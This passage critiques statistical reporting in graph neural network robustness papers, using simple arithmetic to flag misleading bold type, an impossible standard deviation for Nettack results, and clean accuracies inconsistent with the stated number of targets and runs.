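| Ranking methods on noise | Bold type for a lead of one or two targets |

Wu and colleagues' results for Cora illustrate the last error. After poisoning with four changes, the two versions of GIB classified 31.5 and 30.0 per cent of the targets correctly, and the best older defence classified 28.5 per cent correctly. Wu and colleagues print both GIB results in bold as the two best, but GIB's lead over the older defence is at most three points, or about one target in forty.

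Simple arithmetic can reveal other reporting errors. With fifty targets, the rate in a single run must be a multiple of two points. Ngo and colleagues list Nettack's rate against a GCN on Cora as 29.60 ± 0.05. Since 29.60 is not a multiple of two, some runs must have differed by at least two points, so the standard deviation can't be 0.05 points. The 0.05 is almost certainly a fraction, meaning five points, although the ± in the row below, for a defended model, is in points.

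Wu and colleagues describe every figure in their main table as an average over forty targets and five runs. An average over those 200 predictions must be a multiple of 0.5 points. All the figures after an attack meet this condition, but several clean figures don't, including the GCN's 82.6 per cent on PubMed. The clean figures therefore probably come from a different number of runs or nodes, so subtracting the attacked accuracy from the clean accuracy may not give the attack's effect on a fixed set of targets.
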